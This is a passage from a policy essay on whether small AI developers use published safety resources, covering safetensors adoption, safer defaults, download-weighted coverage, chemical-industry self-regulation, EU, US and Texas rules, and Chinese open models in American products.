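Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, found that model owners had accepted only 13.9% of the requests to convert their files to safetensors, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% for requests made in 2023 to 30.6% for those made in 2024. Strangers could request a conversion, so many owners may never have looked at an offer they hadn't asked for. Others had good reason to hesitate. In the few requests that people discussed at any length, owners mostly wanted to know whether the converted file worked, and some reported files that crashed or gave worse results.

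The bot seems more successful in older repositories that were still active. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 repositories that dated from before the format's release and had last changed in 2024. Owners added a safetensors file in 418 updates, 95.7% of them by accepting the bot's request. The sample exaggerates the bot's success, though, because accepting a request in 2024 could itself bring a repository into the sample.

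Of the repositories that accepted a conversion, 98.7% also kept the old file. People who load the model through a recent version of Transformers get the safe copy, but anyone whose software opens the old file is still exposed.

Counts of popular repositories suggest that the unsafe formats have since lost much of their share, although each study measured something different.

| Data from | Source | Sample | Finding |
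|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Casey and colleagues | 22,834 model files in 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories | 59% of files in unsafe formats, 41% in safetensors |
| March 2025 | Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% of repositories contained pickle files |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Qin and colleagues | 10,023 new repositories with over 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% of repositories contained pickle files |

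The 59% is a share of files rather than repositories, and it includes formats such as NumPy and ONNX, which the later studies did not count as pickle. The 44.9% comes from *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) and the 9.3% from *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026). The drop between them exaggerates the change across the hub, because *DITTO* included only repositories from the past year, while *PickleBall* also counted old ones with leftover pickle files. But new repositories better show what developers do now, and over 90% of the popular ones contain no pickle file.

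The share of all models that use safetensors is less certain. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) reports that over 700,000 models used it in 2025. The hub then held about 1.8 million models, so the share would be roughly 39%. Laufer and colleagues report a share of only 6.6% among models released with weights, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts and probably too low. Some models without a pickle file use formats other than safetensors, such as GGUF, which is popular for running language models on personal computers.

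The new default probably explains much of the change, but nobody has isolated its effect. In the older repositories, only about 18 of the 418 updates came from owners who added the format without the bot. Most of these date from after November 2023, when Transformers changed how it saved models. That timing is consistent with an effect from the default, but 18 updates are too few to prove much. The format also loads faster, which gave even developers who didn't care about security a reason to choose it. One developer told the bot's critics that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in the speed.

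These counts cover popular models, so they don't show directly what small developers do. But a small developer who saves a model with a recent version of Transformers gets the safer format without having to know about it. Some large companies also still use pickle. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in new repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### When defaults work better than guidance

The adoption of Safetensors supports the idea that changing a default works better than asking developers to act. Model owners accepted only about one in seven of the bot's offers, even though the bot had already done the work, while most new popular models now avoid pickle. The comparison is imperfect because owners of old models may have moved on to other projects, while people publishing new models are already deciding about files.

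In a second example, Hugging Face's automatic training tools had written 84.8% of the environmental impact sections in model cards as of October 2022. Few cards had such a section, though, because a default reaches only the people who use that software. Transformers had a much greater effect on file formats because so many developers already relied on it.

The main counter-example is the risk sections left blank on tens of thousands of cards. Those sections also came from a default, but developers had to fill them in. Defaults therefore seem to work when the software can do the whole task, as it can with file formats and emissions estimates, but may just produce empty sections when a person has to do the work.

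A default can also fail if it stops existing models from working. PyTorch now restricts pickle files to a short list of approved functions by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models and found that 15.4% had at least one model that would not load under this restriction. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the restriction off so that their models would keep working. Everyone who loads a model through flair's normal method loses the protection, probably without noticing.

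Other safety resources could also be provided by default, though these studies did not test them. Copying a base model's licence into every derivative should be easy, because software can do it automatically and developers lose nothing. A safety classifier that is on by default would probably meet more resistance. It would protect deployers who never change their settings, but others would switch it off when it delayed replies or blocked harmless messages, as Hearthline's engineer did.

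Red-teaming is harder to automate fully. A hub could run a standard set of attacks on each new model and publish the results in the model's card, which would give users more information than a blank heading. But the standard set is unlikely to include a case about a family with children looking for a flat, so Hearthline would still have to write that test itself.

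## Does the shortfall undermine voluntary governance

Voluntary governance relies on firms to reduce AI risks when the law doesn't require it. It assumes that the people whose products create the risks will use the safety resources that others publish, and the evidence suggests that most small developers don't. The shortfall weakens voluntary governance most where harm depends on the finished product or where someone deliberately misuses a model. It matters less for harms that a large laboratory can prevent before anyone builds on its model. Recent laws in Europe and the United States only partly make up for the shortfall, because their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers.

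### How much a few careless developers matter

A high average standard of care does little to prevent the worst harm if that harm comes from the least careful developer. According to Gorwa and Veale, GPT-4chan's creator trained the model on posts from a hateful forum, then used it to run a chatbot that posted more than 30,000 anonymous messages there. Better safety work by every other developer on the hub would not have stopped him. People who fine-tune an open model can also weaken or remove the safeguards its original developer trained into it.

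Customers can't easily reward careful firms. Suppose a rival of Hearthline, the invented five-person firm with the tenant chatbot, paid for a classifier that worked in Polish and tested its product for housing discrimination. A letting agent comparing the two products would see two similar chat windows and probably choose the cheaper product. Sellers have little reason to supply quality that buyers can't judge, a problem economists call a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about.

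On the other hand, most small developers' models have hardly any users. Nearly all the widely used agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can protect many products by improving one filter.

Which argument is right depends on the harm. A request for help making a bomb is dangerous in any product, so a model's provider can block it for everyone. But even if Hearthline rented its model through an API, the provider would probably not notice its chatbot steering families with children away from certain flats, because each reply looks harmless on its own.

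### Counting downloads instead of models

If people mostly use well-documented models, download-weighted coverage (the share of downloads that go to models with a given safety feature) will be much higher than the share of models with that feature. As a formula:

Coverage = Σ(dᵢ × xᵢ) / Σdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the number of downloads of model i, and xᵢ is 1 if that model has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

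According to *What's documented in AI?*, 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card as of October 2022, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The average model with a card therefore had about 12 times as many downloads as the average model without one.

Coverage would be lower for limitations, which many cards leave out. Of the top 100 cards, 39% covered limitations. If models with such cards also received 39% of the downloads of models with cards, coverage would be 0.905 × 0.39 = 0.353, or about 35% of all downloads. At 17.4%, the share among all cards, it would be about 16%. Both results are well above the 7.5% of models that had a limitations section, but both leave most downloads uncovered. The real figure depends on how many downloads went to each of the models whose cards covered limitations.

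More recent data show that downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. The 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week were only about 0.15% of the 1.88 million models on the hub, but they accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

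A hub could therefore cover about half of downloads by focusing on a few thousand models, though ten or twenty would not be enough. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the ten most popular accounted for about 13% of downloads. Downloads became less concentrated after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 and thousands of people began publishing adaptations of it. They became more concentrated again in 2025 with the success of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

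Models published by individual users also rose from 16.5% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 38.7% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69.2% to 37.0%. This weakens the argument that small developers' habits don't matter because nobody uses their models.

Weighting by downloads makes less difference for usage restrictions than for model cards. In 2025, 9.7% of downloads went to models whose licence included an acceptable use policy, down from 14.5% in 2023. Licences of roughly this kind covered about 7% of all models in April 2025, so popular models seem only slightly more likely than models overall to have such a licence.

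### Why downloads are a poor guide to harm

Ideally, a measure of coverage would weight each model by the harm it is likely to cause. Suppose that 90% of downloads go to models with a certain safety feature, but that models without it cause ten times as much harm per download. For every 100 downloads, models with the feature would cause 90 units of harm and models without it would cause 100. Coverage would be 90% by downloads but only 47% by harm.

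The factor of ten is invented, and the real factor could be below one. A model built for harassment may have few downloads and do a lot of damage with each. But a moderate fault in a very popular model can hurt more people than a serious fault in an obscure one.

Download totals also include a lot of low-risk use. The most downloaded models of the past five years include versions of BERT, which other software uses to search or classify text. BERT can classify people unfairly, but it can't chat with a child or explain how to make a weapon. Some downloads involve no real use. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests repeatedly download a small, outdated model. Good documentation for such models would raise download-weighted coverage without preventing much harm.

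### What happened when chemical firms regulated themselves

Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that voluntary programmes can attract firms without changing what they do. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later, the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. By 2000, the association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

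King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other chemical firms, using records of toxic emissions from 3,606 factories between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between firms. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

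The results could reflect adverse selection, where firms with poor records joined to look better, or moral hazard, where membership reduced the pressure on firms to improve. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported emissions more carefully. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period.

The programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave an effect less than a quarter as large.

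One possible reason for the contrast is that an accident damages the firm's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers seem to respond to similar incentives. The safetensors file format protects users from attack and also benefits the developer by loading faster, while a model card's section on bias mainly benefits other people.

Outside checks may not be enough to make voluntary programmes work. King and Lenox suggested that such programmes need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Responsible Care began requiring third-party certification in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found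 no significant effect on accidents either. A firm may be certified for following the right procedures even if those procedures don't reduce emissions or accidents.

Certification may also need to be backed by a penalty. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the researcher Joseph Rees credits with making US nuclear power safer. The institute twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

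Responsible Care may have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one firm did less harm to other firms after the programme began. Published AI safety resources may likewise reassure customers and politicians even if the products are no safer.

The comparison with Responsible Care is limited because its members signed up to a common code, while a developer who downloads a free classifier joins no program and gets no badge. The chemical studies also relied on data that US law required factories to report. Small AI firms generally have no equivalent duty to report the harm their products do, so researchers would find it harder to tell whether voluntary measures had failed.

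### Which firms the current rules reach

Several laws and agreements now go beyond purely voluntary action, but most of them concern large developers.

| Instrument | Start | Whom it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose AI models | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10²³ operations to train, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ |
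| EU transparency rules | August 2026 | Providers and deployers of any size |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | January 2026 | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | The six countries and ten companies that signed it |

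The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet their legal duties under EU law. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of such models, while its safety chapter is only for the few with the most advanced ones. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

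Most small developers never become "providers" under these rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the developer of Hearthline's base model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, Hearthline would have to fine-tune it on more than about 5 trillion to reach that threshold, because the computing power needed to train a given model rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. A set of tenant conversations might contain 10 million tokens, which is 500,000 times fewer.

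The AI Act also exempts open-source developers from writing technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on their models, unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. This spares volunteers some paperwork, but it removes a duty to supply the information that a deployer like Hearthline needs. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that deployers who build on models without this exemption can now complain to the AI Office about inadequate documentation.

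The EU's transparency rules do apply to small deployers. If Hearthline sold its chatbot to letting agents in Dublin, it would have to make sure tenants knew they were talking to an AI. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large firms and the lower one to small firms, so a firm with a turnover of €500,000 could be fined at most €15,000.

Telling tenants that they are talking to an AI would not stop the chatbot from steering families away from flats. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or sort job applications, but they probably don't cover a chatbot for private lettings. The EU has also postponed those rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National authorities, which will enforce much of the Act against smaller firms, are behind schedule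 too. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It affects firms like Hearthline only through the models they build on.

The Texas law rewards the use of published safety resources more directly. It bans a short list of practices, including using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A firm of any size has a defence if it discovers its own violation through red-teaming, or if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows the NIST framework's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. But Hearthline never intended its chatbot to discriminate, so the ban would probably not apply and the firm would not need a defence.

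The Paris Call is voluntary. In November 2026, The Next Web reported that its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google and Meta did not. Small deployers have no obligations under the agreement, though they may benefit if the signatories' models become safer.

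### Chinese models in American products

Rules for large American and European developers also have less effect on deployers who choose models from elsewhere. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. They found that these models were already widely used but that much of this use was hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

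IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two of the companies use such models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not reveal this use, and download counts could badly understate it.

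The report focuses on national security and dependence on China, but its findings also matter for voluntary governance. Many Qwen models have open-source licences that ban no uses, and their model cards contain few terms related to governance, so deployers who choose them have to supply more of the safeguards themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash can afford to test a model before they use it, but a small firm may choose the same model because it is free and then not test it. The report's examples don't show how common this is, because the only other company it names, Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), is also too large.

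*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to develop competitive open models. This might reduce dependence on China, but a deployer who adds no safety classifier to a Chinese model may well not add one to an American model either. Developers can also adapt and rename American open models, just as they can Chinese ones.

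### Ways to reach small developers

No single remedy covers both the models on public hubs and the private products that firms build with them.

| Remedy | What it could improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements set by model hubs | Missing model cards and licence texts | Developers may write filler, and private products stay out of reach |
| Safer defaults in common software | Tasks that software can finish alone | Software can't judge what is risky about a particular product |
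| Procurement rules | Untested products sold to public bodies and large companies | Many small firms sell to neither |
| Legal liability | Carelessness in any product | Victims may not know that AI harmed them, and small firms may be unable to pay |
| Duties on base-model providers | Weak documentation and safeguards at the source | Providers can't foresee every use |

Hub requirements would be least burdensome if they applied only to popular models. Hubs could also work with the organisations that convert models into more efficient formats. Three of these organisations accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. If they always copied the original model's card and licence, a large share of users would receive both.

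Gorwa and Veale think regulators could use model hubs to influence many developers at once. When they wrote in early 2024, hubs fell between the EU's rules for online platforms and its rules for AI, and had to develop their own policies. But requiring a risk section on every model card could backfire. Tens of thousands of developers have already left Hugging Face's template blank, and if the site rejected blank sections, many would probably write a sentence that fits any model.

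Better defaults avoid this problem when software can do the whole job, as it can with file formats and licence texts. But a person would still have to recognise that a chatbot for tenants needs a test for discrimination against families.

If a city council refused to buy a housing chatbot without evidence that it treated families fairly, Hearthline would have a strong reason to run that test. Procurement rules work only if buyers know what to ask, though, and most organisations in the Australian survey had not checked their vendors' claims. Checking a certificate would be easier, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that certificates don't necessarily improve results.

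Liability would give firms a reason to care about any harm that a court could trace to them, even if they publish nothing on a hub. It would work poorly for Hearthline, because a family that never hears about a flat is unlikely to sue. It could also make developers more secretive, since some already leave out limitations for fear of blame. A defence like the one in Texas, for firms that look for and fix faults, would reduce that risk.

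Imposing duties on base-model providers would cover the most products with the least work for small firms. PIRG found that providers required an email address and credit card from toy developers. As a first step, providers could also ask whether the product is for children and, if so, turn on stricter filters by default. This would not help with downloaded models, which run without the provider's involvement.

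### The cost to small firms

Mandatory rules would burden small firms proportionally more than large ones. If compliance took one employee four weeks, it would take about 1.7% of Hearthline's working time for the year, but less than 0.02% of a 500-person firm's. Some small firms might give up on AI products, and some volunteers might stop publishing models. Large laboratories would then face less competition.

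These costs are a good reason to keep the rules for small firms short, but a weaker reason to exempt those firms. A child who asks an AI teddy bear about knives is in the same danger whatever the size of the manufacturer. Rules could depend on the product's risk instead of the firm's size, so that a toy company would have to run safety tests while a student uploading an experiment would have no obligations.

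Lawmakers could also limit small firms' duties to the work that nobody else can do. Providers can filter out requests for weapons, and software can copy licences, but Hearthline would still have to check how its chatbot treats tenants. It could send the chatbot the same enquiry twice, once from a couple and once from a family with children, compare the flats it offers, and repeat the test in Polish. A basic version would take about an afternoon. The EU's duties for general-purpose models would not require this test, because they depend on how much computing power a developer used rather than on what the finished product does.
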